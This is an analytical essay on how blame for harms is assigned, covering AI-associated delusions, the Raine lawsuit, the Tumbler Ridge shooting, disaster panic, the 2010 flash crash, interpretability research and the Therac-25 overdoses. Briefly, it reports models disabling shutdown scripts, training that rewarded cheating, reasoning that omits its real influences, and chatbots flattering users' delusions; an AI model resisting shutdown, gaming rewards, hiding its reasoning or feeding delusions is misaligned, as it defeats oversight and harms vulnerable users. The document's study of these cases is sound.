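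The press reported on chatbots and delusions before the clinical journals did. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, had seen patients whose chatbots confirmed their delusions, but when he began a paper on the subject he found no published clinical reports, so he analysed 20 news stories instead. According to the Romanian broadcaster ProTV (Știrile ProTV, *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*), he is grateful to reporters for noticing the problem so quickly. But he prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", because the evidence linked chatbots with delusions and not with other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised thought.

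John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he complains that any case involving AI gets called AI psychosis, which obscures the people whom a chatbot may have made ill. He and his colleagues distinguish between AI setting off a delusion, amplifying it, helping to write it, and being its subject. People have long had delusions about radio and television, but unlike either, a chatbot replies to the user. The label has also spread well beyond illness. A psychiatrist told TechRadar's *Do you have 'AI psychosis'?* that people apply it to developers who lose sleep because they are so excited by their AI agents.

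Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, made the best count so far by searching the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they judged that a chatbot had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28, or 0.013 per cent. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot amplified distorted ideas the patient already had. In just three, it seemed to set off symptoms in someone who had none. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, summarises the figures in Korean.

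*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) leads with the finding that 17 of the 28 patients, about 61 per cent, were in their first episode of psychosis. The share was about 18 per cent among 17 patients who used chatbots only for everyday purposes. The groups are small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that doctors should ask first-episode patients about their chatbot use.

The figure of 0.013 per cent is a share of all mental health patients at one hospital, so it does not measure the risk to people who use chatbots. It is probably too low, because doctors who never ask about chatbots have nothing to record. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Vanderbilt's clinicians had started looking after they noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, so their experience differed from Torous's.

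An earlier Danish study searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that Østergaard, who co-wrote the study, thought chatbot use contributed significantly to consolidating delusions. BGR also says that AI eased loneliness in "only 32 out of 54,000 patients" and treats this as evidence that chatbots do not help lonely people. But a patient helped by a chatbot would have little reason to mention it to a psychiatrist.

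By late 2026, clinicians had documented patients whose delusions grew with a chatbot's encouragement, but they had not shown that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable. Medical records cannot easily settle the question, because someone may stay up all night talking to a chatbot as a result of becoming psychotic. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania it attributes to drugs. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which may have made him harder to treat.

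Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability interacts with features of the chatbot, above all sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter the user. This is still a hypothesis, but under it both the user and the chatbot contribute to the harm.

### Misuse or design: *Raine v. OpenAI*

A court may have to divide responsibility between a vulnerable user and a product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help with his suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the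 family blames "deliberate design choices" in GPT-4o, the model he used. In Stone's terms, the family's explanation is one of inadvertent cause.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death, as Booth (2025) reported for the Guardian in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*. Its filing, quoted by PC Gamer, cited "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. According to The Decoder, its lawyers also said that the chatbot had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around the warnings.

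OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published at the same time, promised to handle such cases with care and to start with the facts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to disclose "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

Calling Raine's use of ChatGPT "misuse" blames his conduct, and citing facts about his health suggests that the cause lay in his mind. Either could be partly true without clearing OpenAI. The company's claim that ChatGPT referred him to a helpline more than 100 times also helps the family, because it would mean that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and carried on talking. It is also hard to call a use unforeseeable when the terms of service forbid it by name. Defence lawyers routinely plead every available argument,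 though, so these arguments are a poor guide to what anyone at OpenAI believed. The transcripts are much better evidence for both sides, because they would show what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and whether Raine's disguises would have fooled an attentive person.

### When the chatbot entered the Tumbler Ridge story

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. Three days later, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) released an account of her movements on the day of the killings, which The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces from a CBC report. The public did not yet know that ChatGPT was connected to the case.

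That changed ten days after the shooting, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had known of the attacker. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the company had banned her account in June 2025 after its systems detected possible misuse linked to violence, but had not told the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that about a dozen employees had debated the matter and some wanted to alert the authorities. Their leaders decided that the posts did not amount to a "credible or imminent plan". OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the killings.

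On 26 February OpenAI disclosed that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had opened a second account after being banned, and that it discovered the account only after the police named her (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). The company also said that it had since changed its rules, and that under the new ones it would have sent her messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). Altman later apologised to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

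These reports describe a decision by people at a company. They do not establish that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker, a separate claim that would need her conversations as evidence. A working paper by Kimura uses the public reaction as a case study in how people combine a system's causal involvement and an institution's failure into blame for the language model, as though it were a person.

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), published by Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raine family, emphasizes the company's decision. Edelson is an interested party, and its page invites victims' relatives to get in touch, but its emphasis is right on the published facts. Whether the decision was a bad one depends partly on how many other accounts looked equally alarming but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, a number the reports do not include.

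### Does the public panic?

Officials often expect ordinary people to panic in a disaster. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives hid how serious it was from the public and even from government officials, to "ease the level of panic and concern". In *Panic*, the sociologist Clarke (2002) uses the episode to introduce some fifty years of research that contradicts the expectation that people will panic.

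In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the room where staff announced the fire, and most began to file out calmly. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but few fought one another. Clarke concludes that more would have survived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. Two years later, 11 people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. About 8,000 people were waiting outside, more than the area around the doors could hold. When some fell, others formed a cordon to protect them, but people further back could not see what was happening and kept pushing.

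Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. His review *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) shows how reporters can create the impression of panic. A Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later described people fleeing. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

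Survivors also use the word "panic". After an American Airlines jet crashed at Little Rock in 1999, one passenger recalled that "panic set in". He then said that he and several other men had pulled at an exit to widen it, and that he had let a flight attendant and at least six other people out before him. He was frightened, but his behaviour was orderly and generous. Since an honest human witness can misapply the word to a scene he lived through, "panicked" in a message from Replit's agent should be checked against the record at least as carefully.

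Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so the claim that panic is rare rests on many case studies rather than a reliable overall rate. He also accepts that some football crowds have stampeded. Most of his cases lasted minutes or hours and involved a visible danger, so they are weaker evidence about an invisible threat that might last for weeks, as some AI disasters could.

*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) observes that people almost always attribute panic to the general public, and proposes that officials and executives can also fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Its examples include the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The paper calls its argument "evocative, not definitive", so it does not establish that officials panic more often than other people. But an official who withholds a warning for fear of a stampede may leave people with less time to escape.

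### Suicide attackers as madmen

Long before AI harms needed explaining, people attributed suicide attacks to irrationality. Atran (2003) wrote in *Genesis of Suicide Terrorism* that the public regarded Middle Eastern suicide attackers as "crazed cowards" who came from poverty and ignorance. Research had found that the attackers had no appreciable mental illness and were as educated and well off as the people around them.

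Ariel Merari, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, once thought suicide bombers were simply suicidal. New Scientist (2004) reported that he changed his mind after studying the background of every suicide bomber in the Middle East since 1983. Most had none of the usual risk factors for suicide, such as depression, schizophrenia, drug abuse or earlier suicide attempts. According to Scientific American, Nasra Hassan, a United Nations worker, interviewed about 250 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad between 1996 and 1999, and none of the would-be bombers among them struck her as depressed. The magazine adds that terrorist leaders usually screen out mentally ill recruits, which makes sense because a planned attack needs people who can keep a secret and follow instructions.

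An essay on the attacks of 11 September 2001, published by the Library of Social Science, also argues that pathological selfishness cannot explain the attackers, because their plan depended on trust within the group. It adds that their success is a reason to doubt that they were severely depressed.

This evidence has gaps because the attackers are dead, and researchers have to rely on relatives, organisations and people who were stopped before they could attack. Sheehan, reviewing the literature a decade later, wrote that scholars still knew very little about the individuals. Some may well have been suicidal, but mental illness is a poor general explanation. It also leads to the wrong remedy, because people who think the attackers are simply mad will not look at recruitment. Atran wanted communities to learn how to make ordinary people less receptive to recruiters.

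### Where "irrational" stops an inquiry

Calling an act irrational means denying that it was a sensible way to get anything the person wanted. If that is true, there is no point in asking what rewards or instructions led to it, and the only remedy left is to treat, restrain or replace whoever did it. Anything else that contributed to the act stays in place and can affect the next person. Gesser-Edelsburg and Shir-Raz cite a definition of panic based on irrationality, "or the absence of an identifiable cause". The second half of that definition suggests the common mistake of assuming that there is no cause because nobody has found one.

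Clarke's examples show that investigators who blame a crowd's irrationality can miss what other people did to endanger it. In Ghana in 2001, about 130 people died in what the press called a football stampede. Police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000, and the exits were locked. Running from tear gas is reasonable, and the people who fired the gas and locked the exits could have acted differently. Quarantelli reports that disaster researchers see nothing to gain from calling such behaviour irrational, because it makes sense once they know what the crowd could see.

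The same argument applies to AI agents, except that an investigator can ask what training rewarded and what instructions the agent had without deciding whether it has a mind. By asking questions like these, OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some models for cheating. Saying that the models "ran amok" would not have led anyone to that finding.

But an investigator who insists on finding a hidden reason for every act will sometimes invent one, because some harms do involve illness or malfunction. Most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode of a serious condition, and blaming only the software could delay their treatment. Spencer Roux, who worked with Torous to bring in patients' perspectives, stresses that psychosis is treatable. Machines also break down in ways that serve no goal, as Bing's chatbot seems to have done when it lost track of the question.

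A diagnosis, unlike an insult, is based on investigation. A psychiatrist examines the patient against known criteria, and an engineer who reports a malfunction can name the conditions under which it recurs. If either is wrong, a colleague could discover the error. A commentator who calls a stranger or a chatbot unhinged on the day a harm is first reported has usually done no such investigation.

Even when a harm is correctly put down to irrationality, the design can still be questioned. The arena in Cincinnati was safe only while people arrived in the numbers its designers expected. In a reply to criticism by Elon Musk, quoted by BGR, Altman wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and that some "may be in very fragile mental states". A company that knows this can test how its chatbot responds to a deluded user after a thousand messages, much as an arena's owner can work out how many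 people will fit through the doors.

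## When is a harm called impossible to foresee or understand?

A speaker who calls a harm a mystery may mean that nobody foresaw it, that nobody can explain it yet, or that nobody will ever be able to explain it. On the first day, it is often true that nobody can explain the harm yet. It will stay unexplained forever only if the evidence is gone for good or no method could make sense of it, and people can hardly ever know that so early. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented", which strictly means only that nothing like it had happened before, but a listener could easily take the word to mean all three.

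The "flash crash" of the American stock market on 6 May 2010 shows how calling a harm impossible to foresee differs from calling it impossible to understand, because regulators obtained the trading records and researchers argued over them for years. The crash involved older automation, and the harm was financial.

### A typing error

American share indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They rebounded almost as fast, but in between, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

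Within hours, reporters were reporting a theory that a trader had hit the wrong key. Glickel and Ventura (2010), in *Dow Plunges Nearly 1,000 Points After Possible Trader Error on P&G Stock*, repeated a report that someone at the bank Citigroup had typed "b" instead of "m" in a trade involving Procter & Gamble. The next day, IEEE Spectrum's *Man The Hatches!! New York Stock Market Trading Goes Haywire* recounted a version in which the trader had meant to sell $16 million of a contract linked to the S&P 500 share index but had typed $16 billion. Citigroup said it had no evidence that it was involved. iTnews still presented the error as a fact in its headline, *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses*. According to a note added to that story later, regulators discounted the theory on 8 May.

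A trader's typing mistake is easy to picture, and it would have given a baffling event a familiar cause. But the two versions of the story disagreed about what the trader had been selling, which suggests that nobody repeating it had seen the order.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash. On 11 May, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that "We don't know" was "simply not acceptable" as an answer (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, 2010). A week later, the agencies' staffs had still not settled on a cause. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but did not rule any of them out, and listed six hypotheses and findings that the staffs were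 still working on. It also mentioned a trader who had only sold between about 2:32 and 2:51 p.m., but did not yet say that this trader had set off the crash.

### The large sell order

The CFTC and SEC staffs published their full explanation on 30 September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It began with that trader, a mutual fund company that officials identified as Waddell & Reed. To protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices, the company set a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500.

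The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and on 6 May it finished in 20 minutes. According to the September report, an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, because the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time.

The rule about volume treated heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers. This became badly misleading, and the program sold faster as the market got worse. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, which raised the volume of trading and made the program sell more. With few other buyers left, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added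 only about 200 to their holdings.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. Individual shares kept falling. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, and where no real buyers remained, orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to pay. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

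CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected the next day that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. It added that the company had sold them for a legitimate purpose. The figures are a weak defence, because the program was designed to stay at about 9 per cent of volume however much damage it did. A better comparison leaves out the contracts that fast traders were passing among themselves. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales, which was a large part of the selling pressure but less than half.

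Nanex, a market data company, objected instead that the seller had never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the going price. But *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites a later study that found half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. The paper's own analysis weakens the idea that the fast traders' machines behaved erratically. The relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three days before, while the relationship for slower market makers changed. These results are not fully independent of the September report, which drew on an early version of the paper.

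In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit." Five months earlier he had demanded to know specifically what happened. The staffs had since described a sequence of events to which nervous markets, a crude selling rule and the ordinary habits of fast traders all contributed.

### A culprit after five years

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. It alleged that his program kept large sell orders visible for over two hours before the crash, putting close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini.

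The CFTC alleged only that Sarao had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement calling the imbalance of orders "one of the conditions". The CFTC had reason to be cautious, because its complaint alleged that Sarao had used the program on more than 400 trading days, and nearly all of them passed without a flash crash.

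Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the accusation against Sarao with a millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders, including those that never led to a trade. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but they were well away from the current price, as Sarao's were said to be. On the days they sampled, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the price had little or no effect on later prices. They thought the large sell order in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused it, and thought that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result.

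Researchers could not completely rule out that Sarao's orders contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010. Some firm's program might have left the market because of imbalances in orders far from the market price, but researchers cannot inspect the programs that were running or recreate that day's trading. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. His plea is good evidence that he deceived other traders, but not of how much his orders contributed to the crash.

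Aldrich and colleagues also found a delay that earlier accounts had missed. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large share fund started to reach the market late. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the reports were first labelled as late. The researchers left open whether the delay led traders to withdraw because they distrusted the prices they were seeing, or whether the rush of trading had slowed the reports down.

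The flash crash of 6 May now has several partial explanations, each of which answers a different question. The selling program explains why the pressure grew so quickly. The shortage of buyers explains why the market could not absorb a sale as large as one it had absorbed before. The paused trading systems explain why some shares sold for one cent. It is still uncertain how much Sarao's orders and the late reports contributed. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, where the parts interact in complicated ways and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In such a system, people may never stop searching for a single culprit, even after they understand quite well how the harm happened.

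### Warnings nobody put together

The preliminary report described the speed and scope of the price swings as "unprecedented". Yet the exchange already had a safeguard against cascading sales, and the CFTC and SEC staffs noted that it had stopped E-mini trading several times in similar conditions in the autumn of 2008. The exchange's engineers had clearly foreseen this kind of event, though nobody had predicted a crash at 2:45 on 6 May.

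The British sociologist Barry Turner used the reports of official inquiries to reconstruct what people had known before disasters. In "The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters" (1976) and his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he found that events that contradict people's beliefs about danger often build up before a disaster without anyone noticing them or grasping what they mean. He called this period the disaster's incubation period.

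One of his cases was the disaster at Aberfan in Wales. On 21 October 1966, a heap of coal mine waste slid down a hillside onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, said it had been impossible to know about the spring under the heap. But local people knew about the springs, and maps showed them. Waste had slid at Aberfan before, and council officials had written to the Coal Board in 1963 about the danger to the school. The official tribunal rejected the claim that nobody could have known and blamed the Coal Board.

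In 1968 a train hit a lorry carrying a huge transformer across an automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, killing 11 people. The lights and barriers gave about 24 seconds' warning, far less than the lorry needed to get across. The haulage company had written to the railway after a narrow escape at another automatic crossing, but the railway had dismissed the letter.

Turner found that the information was scattered across several organisations, that experts dismissed complaints from outsiders, and that people were often busy with another danger they understood better. At Aberfan, the Coal Board was focused on safety underground. Turner did not conclude that managers were usually wicked or lazy.

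This evidence is biased because inquiries start from a disaster and look backwards, so they find the letters that turned out to be right and miss the alarming ones that came to nothing. Turner's finding is still a good reason to look for earlier warnings whenever someone says that a harm was unforeseeable, but finding one doesn't prove that a reasonable person would have acted on it. The case for blame is stronger if the warning was specific, reached someone who could act, and would have taken little money or effort to act on, as with a request to move a waste heap away from a school.

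### Losing the thread during an event

People in the middle of an event can find it incomprehensible even though others later explain it. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick analysed such a case in "The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations: The Mann Gulch Disaster" (1993), relying mainly on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

On 5 August 1949, 15 firefighters parachuted into Montana to fight what they thought was a routine fire, and a forest guard joined them on the ground. The fire then crossed the gulch below them and raced uphill through dry grass. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He lit a second fire in front of them, stepped into the patch it had burned, and called the others to lie down with him there, where nothing was left to burn, but nobody did. Thirteen men died. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped over the ridge.

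Weick argued that the men's understanding of the fire and their organisation as a crew collapsed together. The fire no longer matched what they had expected. When their foreman ordered them to drop their tools, they realised they were no longer fighting it, and they lost the job that had held them together. They then saw him lighting another fire in its path. This must have looked insane to them, though it was probably the most sensible thing anyone did that day. Lighting such a fire soon became part of firefighters' training.

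This is one disaster with three survivors, told mostly through a book written decades later, so it illustrates Weick's theory better than it tests it. But something similar happened to traders in the flash crash. After their systems paused, they had to decide whether to resume trading. A number of them told investigators that prices were falling across so many markets at once that they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Their bewilderment was reasonable, but it was also one of the causes of the crash, because many firms withdrew and left even fewer buyers.

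Staff at a hospital or power company would probably be bewildered if their AI system started behaving strangely. If they say afterwards that nobody understood what was going on, that is good evidence of how confusing the event was at the time. People with more time and better records are better placed to judge whether it can be explained.

### Jonestown and the duty to explain

On 18 November 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana run by the American preacher Jim Jones. Most drank or were given poison. Hours earlier, gunmen from the settlement had killed Leo Ryan, a visiting congressman, and four other people. Many commentators treated the deaths as madness or pure evil, and scholars of religion said little.

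Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religion at the University of Chicago, thought this silence was a professional failure. In "The Devil in Mr. Jones", an essay in *Imagining Religion* (1982), he argued that scholars who declare a human act unintelligible have given up the task that justifies their profession. Their job was to compare Jonestown with things already known until it stopped looking unique, which did not mean excusing the deaths.

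Smith compared Jonestown to Euripides' play *The Bacchae*, in which a god's worshippers live peacefully in the mountains but turn violent when outsiders come to spy on them. Jonestown too was meant to be a refuge, and the killing began after Ryan had arrived with reporters and left with people who wanted to get out. Smith also compared Jonestown, where people killed their animals, to a religious movement in the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, whose followers destroyed their belongings and animals in the hope of bringing about a new order.

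These comparisons suggest what to look for, but they are hard to test, and Smith offered them as a beginning. They also explain little about those who had no choice, including the children, who were about 300 of the dead. On a tape recorded that day, Christine Miller argues against dying and the crowd shouts her down. An explanation of Jonestown has to cover coercion as well as belief. But the tape supports Smith's main point that these people can be understood, because it records them arguing over reasons.

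### Three kinds of opacity

Smith could assume that the people of Jonestown were human, with fears and hopes that other humans can recognise, but an investigator cannot assume this of an AI model. The model may write like a person but arrive at its actions in a quite different way, so comparing its behaviour with human behaviour could mislead.

"How the machine 'thinks'" (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, gives three reasons why people cannot see how an AI system works. The first is that companies and states keep their methods secret, to protect them from competitors or to stop people from gaming them. The second is that most people cannot read computer code. The third is the scale of machine learning. A program that learns from huge amounts of data may combine thousands of factors in a way that doesn't match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot easily follow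 it. One of Burrell's examples is a network that recognises handwritten numbers without looking for the loops and strokes a person would use to tell an 8 from a 3.

A court order or an outside audit can overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a lay person's lack of technical skill. Only opacity of scale gives any support to the claim that nobody can explain what a system did. The researchers who could not see the trading programs of 6 May 2010 faced secrecy, because the firms that owned the programs presumably knew their rules. It matters which kind of opacity a speaker means, because after an AI disaster a company could truthfully say that nobody fully understands large language models while withholding the logs that would explain most of what happened.

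### What researchers can recover from a model

Interpretability research tries to reduce the opacity that comes from a model's scale by working out what the numbers inside it do. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a substitute for parts of a model. The substitute was easier to read because its components often corresponded to recognisable ideas, and the researchers could trace which components had led to an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated components for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the Texas components helped cause the original answer, because replacing them changed it.

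The same work shows why a model's own explanation may be wrong. The model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When it was asked how it had done this, its output described the standard method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but to add in some other way.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. An agent that works for hours may process many thousands of words before it does any harm.

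Investigators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, as they did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how complete such reasoning is by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, one Anthropic model mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. A motive that appears in the written reasoning is useful evidence, but a motive may have influenced the model even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

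Sometimes the best way to investigate a model's behaviour is to change the instructions and run the task again. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models had disabled a script that was about to shut them down, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted when it gave them clearer instructions that it had written itself. The dispute is unresolved, but each side made a claim that the other could check instead of calling the behaviour a mystery.

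By 2026, researchers could also measure some of the changes that users had been calling breakdowns. "The Assistant Axis" (Christina Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that anyone can download and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how closely a model kept to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Models tended to drift from this role in emotional conversations and in discussions of their own nature. Limiting the drift made harmful answers less common. Engineers can act on this measurement, but it describes only the model's state and doesn't explain why that state led to a particular sentence.

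None of these methods explains by itself why training produced a model that behaves in a certain way; investigators also need the training records. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words, so the same model may delete a database in one run and leave it alone in the next. Investigators can therefore often say only that a certain instruction made the harm much more likely.

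All this work depends on someone having kept the exact model, the text it was processing and a log of what it did. If a company retires the model or deletes the logs before anyone has explained the harm, explaining it may become impossible.

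## Why is the nearest person often blamed first?

After an accident with an automated system, the logs may be unavailable for months, but police can question the operator that same evening. Operators often take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a similar way, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

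### How an operator becomes a crumple zone

First, control moves to the machine. Pilots of modern Airbus planes spend most of a flight monitoring the computers that fly the plane, and in normal conditions the computers override any command that would make it stall. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it.

Formal responsibility stays with the pilot even when an autopilot is flying. American regulations have for decades held the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. The rules for certifying an autopilot treat it as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If it gives that time and the handover still goes badly, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot can be found to have failed.

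The operator is also the most visible person when something goes wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane climbed so steeply that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit's feedback, the training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish found one CNN report that didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors.

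Official inquiries can also blame the nearest people. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the president's commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet the operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, and the commission also called for better control rooms.

Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and the American coverage of them, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She posted a first version of the paper in April 2016, two years before the self-driving car crash that made the idea famous, so she did not fit the idea to that crash. People also suspected the driver after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the pilots after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

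She expects crumple zones to form when an accident is widely publicized right away, when the operator can tell something is wrong but has little power to correct it, and when the machine has worked as designed. If she is right, the first explanation should point to the operator, and later evidence should show that others had more control.

### The Therac-25: "You burned me"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

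The first patient was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia. She felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Her oncologist at first attributed her reddened skin to her disease or to a normal reaction. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not have.

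A patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Staff suspected her heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires did not match the stripes. On 24 February 1986 AECL, the machine's manufacturer, wrote to the hospital that the damage could not have come from "any malfunction of the Therac-25 or by any operator error". A month later a man in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during treatment, and AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. An independent firm looked for one and found none.

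AECL at first denied that there had been an overdose, which cleared the operator as well as the machine. The crumple zone idea would instead predict that the operator gets the blame. Suspicion fell on things even closer to the patient than the operator was: her illness, her heating pad and the hospital's wiring.

AECL supported its denial with two pages of technical reasons and claimed that changes made in September 1985 had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The changes were to a position switch that the company suspected of causing an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, but its engineers had never reproduced the failure. Leveson and Turner also found that the company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. The letter to Yakima said there had apparently been no similar injuries, but AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury seven months earlier,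 and the woman in Marietta had been suing the company since November.

The denial lasted only days after a second overdose at Tyler, on 11 April 1986. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, corrected it, and started the beam. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. After much practice, Hager could produce the message at will, and he found that it depended on typing quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

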